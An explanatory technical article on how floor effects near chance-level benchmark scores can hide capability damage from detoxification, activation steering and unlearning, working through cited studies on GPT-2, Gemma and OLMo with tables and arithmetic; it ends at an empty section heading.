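# Detecting capability damage from safety interventions when benchmark scores sit near chance

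## What a claim of preserved capability says and how it is usually tested

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Researchers often change a trained model for safety reasons, such as to stop it writing abuse, shift a tendency in its behaviour, or remove knowledge that could help someone do harm. A paper proposing such an intervention usually claims that it worked and that it left the model's other abilities intact. The evidence for the second claim, called the preservation claim, is normally a table comparing the changed model with the unmodified model on a few standard tests. Such tables are common in work on detoxification, activation steering and unlearning.

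### Detoxification, activation steering and unlearning

Detoxification lowers the rate at which a model writes profane, insulting or hateful text. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods into three families. Fine-tuning trains the model further, on cleaner text or on pairs of answers with one marked as preferred, which changes its weights (the numbers learned in training). Decoding methods leave the weights unchanged and alter how the model generates text, typically by using a classifier to make toxic continuations less likely. Model editing intervenes on directions inside the network that are associated with toxicity. Any of these methods could damage other capabilities. A model uses the same weights for every task, so training it to be polite may also change how it handles arithmetic or medical text, and decoding methods can make its output less coherent.

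Activation steering changes a model's activations, the vector of numbers it computes for each token at each layer, while the model runs. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, describes the standard method. It uses N prompts, each with one answer that shows a behaviour and one that shows its opposite. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations h⁺ and h⁻ for the two answers at a chosen layer, v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻). This vector is rescaled to a common length, and as the model writes, each activation x at that layer is replaced with x + αv, where α sets the direction and strength of the push. Other researchers take v from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks activations down into many features, some of which people can interpret. Subtracting the vector of a toxicity feature, for example, is a form of detoxification. Steering puts other abilities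 at risk because concepts inside the model are not independent, so a push along one can move others. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, call this concept entanglement. Similarity between steering directions is a limited guide to these side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models, and similarity explained at most 23% of the coupling.

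Unlearning tries to remove specified knowledge after training. The texts to remove form the forget set, and a retain set represents what the model should keep. Ideally, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), the result would be indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining is too expensive, so unlearning methods approximate it. The crudest method, gradient ascent, reverses the training updates on the forget texts to make them less probable. Most methods add a second term that penalises change on the retain set. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) gives the total as forget loss + α × retain loss. According to *SHRED* (2026), unlearning without the second term can damage a model's linguistic structure or make it refuse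 too much.

Damage from unlearning also spreads beyond the text being unlearned. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, used gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with 100 different forget sets of Wikipedia passages. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, rose on average 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other passages from the same topic and 2.4-fold on unrelated topics.

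### How a multiple-choice test produces a score

Most of the tests in a preservation table are multiple-choice, and in many of them the model never writes an answer. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes the main variants. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator computes the probability of each full answer text as a continuation. In the lettered format, the prompt also lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the four letters. In both formats, the option with the highest score counts as the model's choice, and accuracy is the share of questions where that option is correct.

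Cloze scoring puts long answers at a disadvantage because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Suppose the question is which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis, and the model gives "oxygen" a log-probability of −3.0 and "carbon dioxide" −4.2. "Oxygen" has the higher raw sum, so the model is marked wrong. Dividing each sum by the answer's length in characters (6 and 14) gives −0.50 and −0.30, so "carbon dioxide" now scores higher and the model is marked right.

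A third way is to have the model write a response and take the answer from the text. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense benchmark, uses option probabilities for models without instruction training and written answers for models with it. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot see the probabilities of many commercial models, so those models can only be tested through written answers.

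The scoring method can determine whether a test shows a gain or a loss in accuracy. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) examines quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. After quantization, one 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the same 2,000 questions rose by 9.8 points under length-normalised cloze scoring but fell by 13.6 points under lettered scoring. Before-and-after comparisons of steered or unlearned models depend on the same scoring choices, although quantization is not itself a safety intervention.

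### Chance level, perplexity and KL divergence

The chance level of a test is the score expected from random guessing. On 1,000 questions with four options each, a guesser gets about 250 right, so the chance level is 25%. A model that scores 27% is 2 points above chance, so damage that reduced it to guessing would lower its score by only about 2 points. Qian and colleagues describe a rescaling that shows how far a score is above chance. It subtracts the chance level from the score and divides the result by the distance from chance to a perfect score, so an accuracy of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20.

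Perplexity is measured on ordinary text, without questions. For each token, the evaluator records the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities and takes the exponential of the average. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Halving all three probabilities doubles the perplexity to 8. Lower is better, and because there is no upper limit, perplexity can keep rising as a model gets worse. However, a large change in perplexity may not mean a large change in accuracy. When Su and colleagues turned their Wikipedia passages into multiple-choice questions, a 2.3-fold rise in perplexity on unrelated topics accompanied a 2.9-point drop in accuracy.

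Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two models' probabilities directly, without reference to a correct answer. If p is the unmodified model's distribution over next tokens at a given point in a text, and q is the changed model's, the divergence is the sum over tokens of p × log(p/q). It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For example, if there are two possible tokens, and the unmodified model gives them probabilities of 0.50 each while the changed model gives them 0.75 and 0.25, the divergence is 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.75) + 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.25), or about 0.14. Swapping the two models changes the result to about 0.13. KL divergence responds to any change in the predictions, including changes the intervention was meant to make, so a high value shows that the model is different but not whether it is worse.

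### The preservation claim from 2020 to now

An early version of the claim appears in *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which gave the field its standard set of 100,000 sentence openings for provoking toxic text. The researchers tried five ways of detoxifying GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model: further training on non-toxic documents, training with toxicity labels, boosting non-toxic vocabulary, setting the probability of listed swearwords and slurs to zero, and PPLM, which uses a classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generates text. They checked whether quality had survived by measuring perplexity on held-out web text of the kind GPT-2 had learned from. The unmodified model scored 18.04 and the detoxified versions scored between 18.13 and 19.00. The researchers inferred from this that lower toxicity did not "come at the cost of weakening the language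 model".

This was a reasonable sanity check, and in one respect it was better than much of what followed, because perplexity would have revealed a badly damaged model. But the conclusion covers more than was measured. Gehman and colleagues didn't specify how large a rise in perplexity would count as weakening, and 19.00 is about 5% above 18.04. Predicting web text is also only one ability. Their table omits the word filter and PPLM, although PPLM produced the least toxic text of the five.

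Since then the evidence has shifted towards benchmarks. Unlearning papers call preserved capability "model utility", and *ConceptGuard* (2026) lists it with forget quality as one of the two usual criteria. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) uses a typical current measure, which divides the score after unlearning by the score before on each of five tests and averages the ratios. The tests are MMLU (exam questions from many academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (choosing the plausible continuation of a scene), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and perplexity on WikiText-2, with the perplexity ratio inverted so that higher is better.

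The ratio is misleading when scores are near chance. If a model scores 26% on four-option questions before the intervention and 25% after it, the ratio is 0.96, which suggests nearly complete retention even though the model has lost the only percentage point it had above chance. Atil and colleagues avoid this by applying the chance correction to MMLU before combining it with anything else.

Raj's procedure is stricter. He fixes a tolerated loss of 1, 3 or 5 points and accepts a steering strength only if the lower confidence bound on the change in score is within that loss on each of MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Some interventions that passed still degraded abilities outside those three tests.

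### "We found no difference" and "there is no difference"

"We found no difference" describes a test result. It supports the claim that there is no difference in the model only if harm to the model would probably have changed that result. Papers easily confuse the two. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) report capability scores whose differences all lie within 1.2 standard errors (the standard error is the typical size of the random error in a score) and conclude that their method preserves general capability. They may well be right, but a modest real loss would often produce differences that small too. Supporting the stronger claim requires a different procedure, such as an equivalence test, which checks whether the loss is smaller than a margin declared beforehand.

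An unchanged score has three possible causes. The intervention may have done no harm. It may have done harm that was too small to distinguish from noise. On a test of 100 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so a true loss of 5 points can easily go unnoticed. Or the unmodified model may already have been scoring near chance, which left the score no room to fall. Adding questions does not fix this last problem, called the floor effect.

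In *Forgetting-MarI*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on a Harry Potter novel, then applied several unlearning methods to a tenth of the novel's sentences. Gradient ascent, with nothing to protect the rest of the model, destroyed it.

| Test | Chance level | Before unlearning | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 23% | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | about 25% | 23% | 22% |
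| ARC-Easy | about 25% | 46% | 24% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 36% | 25% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 50% | 66% | 53% |
| WikiText perplexity per word | none | 30.8 | about 2 × 10⁴³ |

A model with perplexity that high is unusable. Scores fell on every test where GPT-2 Large had started well above chance, but not on MMLU or ARC-Challenge, so those two tests alone would not have revealed the damage. On MMLU, the damaged model scored higher than the models produced by every other method in the comparison. Xu and colleagues note this and recommend also checking perplexity or token-level confidence.

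Other papers have presented such scores as good results. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) reports MMLU accuracies of 0.00, 0.19, 0.21 and 0.26 for four unlearning variants and presents the 0.26 as the best preservation of utility. That is one percentage point above chance, and the table has no row for the unmodified model. How low a score can go depends on the scoring method. When the model's answer is taken to be the most probable of the four options, even a ruined model scores about 25%, so the 0.00 suggests that the evaluators scored generated text instead and found no usable answers.

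### Why researchers still use small models

The leading models of 2026 score far above chance on all of these tests, so the floor effect is mostly a problem for small or weak models. Researchers still use such models, partly because interpretability work needs tools that already exist for the model being studied. Goyal and colleagues say they chose GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma-2-2B mainly because open SAEs existed for them. They found that GPT-2 Small's benchmark scores held up under steering while its text deteriorated badly. Yang and colleagues likewise used the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, with concepts drawn from Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for that family.

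Researchers also use small models because their budgets or computing resources are limited. The 124-million-parameter GPT-2 was the largest model that Gehman and colleagues' budget allowed, and Atil and colleagues cite limited compute for staying with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The choice of model can also depend on the benchmark. Tang and Khanna used Llama-2-7B for one unlearning benchmark because the benchmark's makers had released the necessary reference models only for Llama-2-7B. Small models are also worth studying in their own right, since people increasingly run them on limited hardware. Abbas and colleagues, who tested eight models below 2 billion parameters, observe that models of this size "often sit near floors and chance levels".

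## A detoxified GPT-2 that became incoherent while its benchmark scores held

Goyal and colleagues measured toxicity, fluency and standard benchmark scores on the same steered models. With GPT-2 Small, the strongest steering removed nearly all the toxicity but made nearly all the text incoherent, while benchmark scores barely changed. The researchers concluded that the model's knowledge was intact. However, GPT-2 Small already scored near chance on most of those benchmarks, so its scores had little room to fall.

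### How the steering worked

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) for GPT-2 Small has about 25,000 features. Each has a fixed direction, and nearly all of them are zero for any one token. To find the toxic features, Goyal and colleagues fed it a string of profane and derogatory words, took the ten features that responded to the most tokens, and discarded those whose published descriptions were unrelated to toxicity. They did this at layers 5 and 10 of the model's 12, which left a handful of features at each.

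The main method, constant steering, subtracts a multiple of a toxic feature's direction v from the activation x of every token, whatever the text is about, giving x − s·m·v. Here m is the largest value the feature reached on the SAE's training data, and s is the steering strength, set to 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5. The researchers tried the features one at a time and reported whichever reduced toxicity most.

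These steering strengths are large. When the researchers ran 100 batches of text through the SAE, their layer-10 feature was at zero more than 99.5% of the time, so an ordinary token usually contains none of it. At a strength of 2.5, constant steering still subtracts two and a half times the largest amount seen in the training data. GPT-2's later layers would rarely, if ever, have received activations like that.

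Goyal and colleagues also tried gentler methods. Feature ablation only sets the toxic feature to zero. Conditional steering subtracts the feature's direction only from inputs, or only at tokens, where the feature's activation exceeds a tenth of its maximum.

### What happened to toxicity, fluency and accuracy

To measure toxicity, the researchers used the 1,199 hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. The model continued each prompt for 20 tokens, always taking the most probable token, and Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored the result. Constant steering at layer 5 brought average toxicity close to zero at strengths of 2 and 2.5, lower than any competing method did.

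OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated the fluency of 250 randomly drawn continuations as 0 (incoherent), 1 (somewhat incoherent) or 2 (coherent). Constant steering at a strength of 0.5 left GPT-2 Small about as fluent as before, but at 1.5 and above, nearly everything it wrote was incoherent. Conditional steering harmed fluency much less but also removed less toxicity. When GPT-4o-mini rated one set of Gemma continuations three times, its ratings matched 87.6% of the time, and that much inconsistency can't explain a shift to almost total incoherence.

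To test capability, they compared the unmodified model with the ablated model and with the model under constant steering at 2.5, the highest strength, averaging over the two layers. The seven tests were zero-shot, with no worked examples in the prompt. Most differences were within the standard errors. GPT-2 Small's largest drop, about 6%, was on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. The researchers concluded that steering had not compromised the model's "general knowledge, understanding and reasoning capabilities".

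### How much GPT-2 Small had to lose

Goyal and colleagues present their per-task accuracies in a bar chart. The four GPT-2 Small scores below are for the same unmodified model and come from *Coherence boosting* (2021), a paper on how language models use long contexts. A dash marks a missing score. The constant-answer score is what a model would get by always choosing the most common answer.

| Task | Chance level | Constant-answer score | Unmodified GPT-2 Small |
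|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25% | about 25% | 43.8% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 25% | about 25% | 28.9% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25% | about 25% | 19.0% |
| OpenBookQA (applying a science fact) | 25% | about 25% | – |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 50% | about 53% | 51.3% |
| WinoGrande (which noun fits the blank?) | 50% | about 50% | – |
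| BoolQ (yes/no reading questions) | 50% | about 62% | – |

The 160-million-parameter model in *Pythia* (2023), a family of open models built for research, is similar in size to GPT-2 Small. It scored 53.1% on WinoGrande, and a version trained on deduplicated text scored 49.7%, each with a standard error of 1.4 points. These scores suggest roughly what to expect from GPT-2 Small, since the first model almost exactly matched its results on ARC-Easy (43.5%) and ARC-Challenge (18.8%).

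ARC-Easy was the only benchmark where GPT-2 Small scored far enough above chance for its score to drop much. It was 4 points above chance on HellaSwag, slightly below the constant-answer score on RTE, and 6 points below chance on ARC-Challenge. ARC-Challenge includes only questions that simple word-matching methods got wrong, so a weak model that relies on word associations tends to pick wrong answers. Damage that reduced GPT-2 Small to random guessing would therefore have raised its ARC-Challenge score.

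Averaging across tasks makes the damage even harder to detect. GPT-2 Small's mean over the four tasks with known scores is 35.75%, and the mean chance level is 31.25%. If the model lost all ability, its average would fall by only 4.5 points, because its ARC-Challenge score would rise to chance and offset part of the losses on the other tasks.

The BoolQ drop, the largest change in the GPT-2 comparison, is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect the model answering "yes" less often rather than a loss of reading ability. About 62% of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that ignores the passage can score anywhere from 38% to 62% depending on how often it says "yes". If such a model began saying "yes" 25 percentage points less often, its score would fall by 6 points with no change in its reading ability.

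### Did steering damage word choice and leave knowledge alone?

Goyal and colleagues attribute the incoherence mainly to "difficulty in selecting appropriate replacement tokens". On this reading, the steered model keeps its knowledge, but steering blocks the words it would have used and it fails to select good substitutes.

This could well be right, because a multiple-choice test doesn't require the model to write anything. Suppose the unmodified model gives the right answer a probability of 0.20 and a wrong one 0.05. Steering then raises a junk token to 0.90 and divides every other probability by ten, leaving 0.02 and 0.005. The model writes junk when it continues the text. But the evaluator compares only the listed options, and the right answer is still four times as likely as the wrong one. Mistakes also accumulate in free writing, because each bad token becomes part of the text that the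 model continues from.

However, a model that had lost its knowledge would have produced much the same scores on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge, RTE and probably WinoGrande, so those results don't show which explanation is right.

The ARC-Easy result gives the researchers' claim some support. ARC-Easy started nearly 19 points above chance and fell by at most about 6, because BoolQ had the largest drop. In contrast, Xu and colleagues' ruined GPT-2 Large fell to chance on ARC-Easy. The steered model therefore probably kept much of its ability to answer easy science questions. But the published results average over two layers, so a 6-point drop could also mean a 12-point loss at one layer and none at the other. A single informative test is also weak evidence for a claim about general knowledge, understanding and reasoning.

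Whether the model was damaged also depends on what counts as capability. GPT-2 Small is a model for continuing text, so if it can no longer write a sentence, it has lost its main ability, whatever facts remain in its weights.

### The Gemma half of the study

The same paper offers better support for its claim that capabilities were preserved in a larger model. Goyal and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, which has about 18 times as many parameters as GPT-2. It scores well above chance on most of the seven tasks, so its scores had room to fall if the intervention caused serious damage. The largest drop was about 2%, on RTE, again at a strength of 2.5.

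This time, the fluency results matched the benchmark results. Under constant steering, the share of fully or partly fluent text stayed roughly stable as steering strength rose, even though toxicity fell to 0.11 at layer 10. The researchers also asked the instruction-tuned version of Gemma about the history of a swearword and why slurs are harmful. With conditional steering, it still gave sensible answers, though it altered some of the offensive words.

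Even in Gemma, conditional steering applied to whole inputs at layer 20 produced noticeably more incoherent text at the highest strength, and the benchmark comparison covered only ablation and constant steering. It is also unclear why steering damaged Gemma's output less than GPT-2's. Goyal and colleagues suggest that larger models may tolerate steering better, but the two SAEs also had different designs, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

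### A detoxification paper that used perplexity for the small model

Goyal and colleagues say they took their seven tasks from earlier work, including a paper that had applied them more selectively. That paper, *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024), introduced ProFS. The method compares a model's activations on toxic and non-toxic sentences, finds the main directions in which they differ, and removes those directions from the weights. Uppaal, He and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) and on four models of 6 to 7 billion parameters.

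Uppaal and colleagues ran the seven tasks only on "larger language models with zero-shot prediction capabilities". They left out GPT-2 Medium, which has a dash in the capability row of their results table. Goyal and colleagues then ran the same tasks on GPT-2 Small, which is about a third the size of GPT-2 Medium.

For GPT-2 Medium, which Uppaal and colleagues considered too weak for the benchmarks, the evidence on side effects was perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles. ProFS cut toxicity from 48.0% to 26.8% and raised perplexity from 29.70 to 32.50, an increase of about 9%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, cut toxicity less, to 36.4%, and left perplexity almost unchanged at 29.86. Perplexity therefore showed a side effect of ProFS that was nearly absent with DPO. It is unclear whether a 9% rise matters,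 and Uppaal and colleagues set no limit in advance.

Goyal and colleagues avoided perplexity because the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are adversarial, and text that follows them can have unusually high perplexity. That is a fair reason not to measure perplexity on those continuations, but they could have measured it on Wikipedia text before and after steering. This would have shown how much strong steering had damaged GPT-2 Small's predictions of ordinary prose.

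### Incoherent text looks safe

Some of the apparent safety gain is probably a by-product of the damage. Detoxify measures abusive language, and a string of meaningless tokens contains very little of it. At the steering strengths that gave near-zero toxicity on GPT-2 Small, nearly all the text was incoherent. Uppaal and colleagues saw the same effect when a faulty version of their edit broke GPT-2 Medium. The broken model scored as far less toxic than the model with the working edit.

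This distorts comparisons between methods. A method that keeps the model fluent will let some toxic text through, so it will score worse on toxicity than one that makes the model incoherent. A better headline figure would be the share of continuations that are both fluent and non-toxic. For GPT-2 Small under constant steering at 1.5 or above, that share would be close to zero.

A safety test can go wrong in this way even when the judge has a separate label for nonsense. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran 26 models of up to 4 billion parameters through five widely used benchmark suites. On four of them, each response scored 0 if it was harmful, 1 if it was safe (usually a clear refusal) and 0.5 if it was ambiguous. Gibberish and irrelevant replies belong in the ambiguous group. The results on AirBench, a suite of 5,694 prompts based on regulations and company policies,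 include these:

| Model | Harmful | Ambiguous | Safe | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7% | 69% | 24% | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 XL | 25% | 58% | 17% | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2-3B Instruct | 43% | 7% | 50% | 0.53 |

GPT-2 Small has a safer mean score than a Llama model that gave safe responses twice as often, and than GPT-2 XL, a version with twelve times as many parameters. It produced the fewest harmful responses of the three, but mostly because it rarely produced a usable response of any kind. Shaik and colleagues call this a confound between capability and safety. Across all the prompts, ambiguous labels were more common where the models' replies had high perplexity and little similarity to the prompt.

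Under this scoring rule, damage can also raise a safety score. One chat model in the study, Danube2-1.8B, gave harmful responses to 70% of the AirBench prompts and had a mean score of 0.25. If an intervention reduced its output to gibberish and the judge labelled every reply ambiguous, its score would double to 0.50. The effect is stronger with a toxicity classifier such as Detoxify, because it has no middle category and can give nonsense a nearly perfect score.

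Shaik and colleagues recommend reporting the share of ambiguous responses alongside the mean. They also propose multiplying the mean by the share of responses that are not ambiguous. This lowers GPT-2 Small from 0.59 to 0.18 and drops it 14 places in the ranking, while Llama 3.2-3B falls only from 0.53 to 0.49. The adjusted figure is crude because both harmless confusion and damage lower it, but it would stop a broken model from rising in the ranking.

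### The same problem in a 1-billion-parameter unlearning contest

Unlearning research has a close parallel. In the competition described in *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025), 24 teams tried to remove specified documents from the 7-billion and 1-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, an open model. The organisers had first trained both versions to memorise invented stories, invented biographies containing personal details, and real biographies from Wikipedia. They then ran each team's code on private sets of documents to forget and retain.

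The final score averaged three numbers. The first combined how well the model had forgotten the forget set and kept the retain set. The second was high if an attacker could not use the model's predictions to tell which texts it had trained on. The third was accuracy on MMLU. To exclude methods that simply wrecked the model, the organisers disqualified any 7B entry whose MMLU accuracy fell below 37.1%, three-quarters of the original score. They set no such limit for the 1B model because its original accuracy was "close to random chance".

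Ramakrishna and colleagues recognised the floor effect but kept MMLU as a third of the 1B score. The five leading 1B entries scored between 24.2% and 25.0% on MMLU, which could separate their final scores by less than 0.003. Those final scores ranged from 0.483 to 0.688, so MMLU had almost no influence on the ranking. The organisers write that unlearning had "minimal impact" on MMLU for the 1B model. The scores did change little, but they were already near chance and had little room to fall.

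One team's results show how MMLU could have missed damage to the 1B model. Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, applied gradient ascent with a retain-set term to only the first few layers of each model. The 7B model's MMLU accuracy fell from 50.9% to 27.5%, and the organisers disqualified the entry, which would otherwise have had the highest final score. The 1B model's accuracy fell from about 27% to 24.3%, and the entry came second.

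In their abstract, Agrawal and Huang describe the 1B result as "maintaining 88% of baseline MMLU accuracy". Elsewhere they call the same change a 22% decrease, although a fall from 27% to 24% is a decrease of 11%. The model began about 2 points above chance and ended with no margin at all. Agrawal and Huang conclude that their method scales badly, and suggest that larger models need fewer training steps. The results would look the same if the method had seriously damaged both models but only the larger one had started far enough above chance for its score to show the damage. The 1B model did reach 94% accuracy on the retain set, so it kept some ability. But the method trains directly on retain-set documents, so that figure is weak evidence about its other knowledge.

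Damage was common on the 7B model. *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark paper from the same research group, reports considerable MMLU losses for all four standard unlearning methods tested, with gradient ascent the worst.

Gradient ascent also shows how damage can inflate an unlearning score. Agrawal and Huang report that on the 7B model it scored 0 on the forget-and-retain measure, 0.912 on resistance to the attacker and 0.269 on MMLU. A model that predicts all text badly reveals little about what it trained on, which would explain the 0.912. The three scores average 0.394, higher than the fourth-placed team's 0.376. Only the MMLU limit would have kept such an entry off the 7B leaderboard, and the 1B leaderboard had no limit. One of the competing teams also warns, in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), that attack resistance and text-overlap scores alone are not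 enough to judge whether unlearning has succeeded.

These checks are easier with larger models. Atil and colleagues unlearned both toxicity and dangerous knowledge from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They multiply the unlearning score by chance-corrected MMLU accuracy, so a model at or below chance gets zero no matter how well the unlearning worked. By that rule, all five leading 1B entries in the SemEval competition would score zero, and so would an entry that did no damage but happened to score 25% on MMLU.

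## Checking whether the unmodified model scores above chance

The unmodified model's row is the first to read in a preservation table. If that model scored near chance, the floor effect could hide any damage. The check needs only arithmetic and the published scores, but finding the right floor is harder because it is not always 100% divided by the number of options.

### How much of a score damage can remove

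Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. It gets every question it knows right, plus a fraction c of the others, where c is the chance level. Its expected score is

score = k + (1 − k)c = c + (1 − c)k

The first term, c, is the same for every model. An intervention that lowers k to a smaller value k′ lowers the score by (1 − c)(k − k′). The score can fall by at most (1 − c)k, the unmodified model's entire margin above chance, which happens when k′ is zero.

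A model that scores 28% on four-option questions has k = (0.28 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.04, so it knows 4% of the answers. Losing all of that knowledge would lower its score by 3 points. Losing half would lower it by 1.5 points, which is about one standard error on a test of 1,000 questions. For a model that scores 70% on the same questions, k is 0.60, and losing half of its knowledge would lower its score by 22.5 points. The same proportional loss would therefore be clearly detectable only in the 70% model.

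It helps to divide any drop by the number of points the unmodified model scored above chance, which gives the share of measurable ability the model has lost. A model that scored 3 points above chance and drops 1.5 points has lost 50%, as has a model that scored 45 points above chance and drops 22.5.

When questions differ in format, the chance level has to be calculated. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) averages 1 / (number of options) over all the multiple-choice questions and gets 28%. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) calculates the expected score from random guessing on Vietnamese exams under the 2025 marking scheme. This ranges from 19.75% in mathematics, where guessing earns nothing on one part of the exam, to 27.25% in five other subjects.

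### Partial knowledge and scores below chance

The formula treats every question as either known or unknown, but a model may only be able to rule out some of the options. If it could eliminate two wrong options on every four-option question and then guessed, it would score 50%. The formula would give k = 1/3, although the model knows none of the answers outright. So k is better read as an index of ability than as the fraction of answers the model knows. The limit on the drop still holds, provided a ruined model would score c.

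Scores below chance make k negative. GPT-2 Small's 19.0% on ARC-Challenge, for instance, gives −0.08, and damage would raise that score.

*Second Language Acquisition of Neural Language Models* (2023) discusses this problem for BLiMP, a grammar test with two choices per item. On some grammatical contrasts, models prefer the wrong rule so consistently that their accuracy approaches zero. Some models in the paper scored 0 on certain subtests and 100 on others, for an average of about 50, the chance level. If an intervention made such a model guess at random, its score on each of those subtests would move by about 50 points, but the total would stay near 50. When a total is at chance, the subtest scores are worth checking before concluding that the model has no ability to lose.

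### When one fixed answer scores higher than guessing

A failing model may give the same answer every time instead of guessing at random. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) reports how often each letter is correct on MMLU: 22.9% for A, 24.7% for B, 25.5% for C and 26.9% for D. A model that always chooses the same letter can therefore score from about 23% to 27%, depending on the letter. In the social science subjects, D is correct 31.1% of the time, so a model that always chose D would appear to be about 6 points above chance.

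Some models choose the same letter on almost every multiple-choice question. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, compressed an 0.8-billion-parameter model by restricting most of its weights to three values per layer. Compression isn't a safety intervention, but they made the same kind of before-and-after comparison. The compressed model scored 22.97% on MMLU and chose A on 13,852 of 14,042 questions. In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024), 17 models always gave A the highest probability. The researchers also shuffled the options to see whether models were following the letter or the text beside it, and 11 of 13 models kept choosing A regardless of the text.

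On tests with two possible answers, a model that always gives the same answer can score far above 50%. Malik and colleagues' modified model did this on three tests, scoring 62.7% on BoolQ, 69.7% on MRPC (judging whether two sentences mean the same thing) and 65.7% on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). The original model had the same three scores, so it was probably also giving one answer throughout each test. Dividing the new scores by the old ones gives 100% retention on all three tests, although neither model showed any ability to do them.

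To screen out such results, Malik and colleagues count a task only if the model passes two tests. Its accuracy must exceed the chance level or the constant-answer score, whichever is higher, by two standard errors, and its balanced accuracy must exceed chance by two standard errors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on each type of question, so a model that always answers "yes" gets 100% on questions whose correct answer is "yes", 0% on those whose correct answer is "no", and a balanced accuracy of 50%.

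Malik and colleagues counted a task only if the model beat the constant-answer score by two standard errors. This is a good rule, but they applied it to the compressed model, which removes the tasks where damage was worst. ARC-Challenge fell from 38.5% to 27.1%, below the constant-answer score of 27.8%, so it doesn't count towards their headline figure of 77.1% average retention over ten tasks. They do say that the figure describes a selected subset. To support a claim that capabilities were preserved, tasks should be selected using the unmodified model's scores, before anyone looks at the changed model. The 77.1% is also calculated from raw scores. On SST-2, a two-way sentiment test, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 59.3% after compression, which counts as 67% retention. Measured above the 50% chance level, the score fell from 38.0 points to 9.3, which is 24% retention.

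Trying several prompts and keeping the best also raises the score expected from guessing, because the best of several random guessers will usually beat chance. On 100 four-option questions, the best of ten random guessers would average about 32%. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose using this expected maximum as the baseline instead of ordinary chance. When they chose the best worked examples for six models on 16 tasks, more than 20% of the results that beat ordinary chance did not beat the stricter baseline.

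### The floor depends on how the evaluator scores answers

When the evaluator compares the probabilities of the full answer texts, as in cloze scoring, the model sees no letters to favour, and the relevant floor is what it would score without reading the question. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) calls this the answer-only baseline. To measure it, the evaluator removes the question and picks the answer text to which the model assigns the highest probability. If wording alone makes the correct answers more probable, this baseline will be above chance, and a model that had lost all understanding of the questions could still reach it.

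Changing the scoring method can also bring the unmodified model's score close to chance. After finding that their compressed model almost always chose A, Malik and colleagues switched from scoring the answer letters to scoring the answer texts. The compressed model then scored 27.3% on MMLU and the original scored 27.0%, a retention of 101%. But the original had scored 44.7% with letters. The new method removed the letter bias but also lowered the original model's score almost to chance, so the comparison could no longer show a loss.

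Malik and colleagues found a capability loss by training a simple classifier to pick out the correct answer from each model's internal activations. The classifier was right 43.8% of the time with the original model and less than 27% of the time with the compressed one.

### An RTE score that stayed the same while other scores fell

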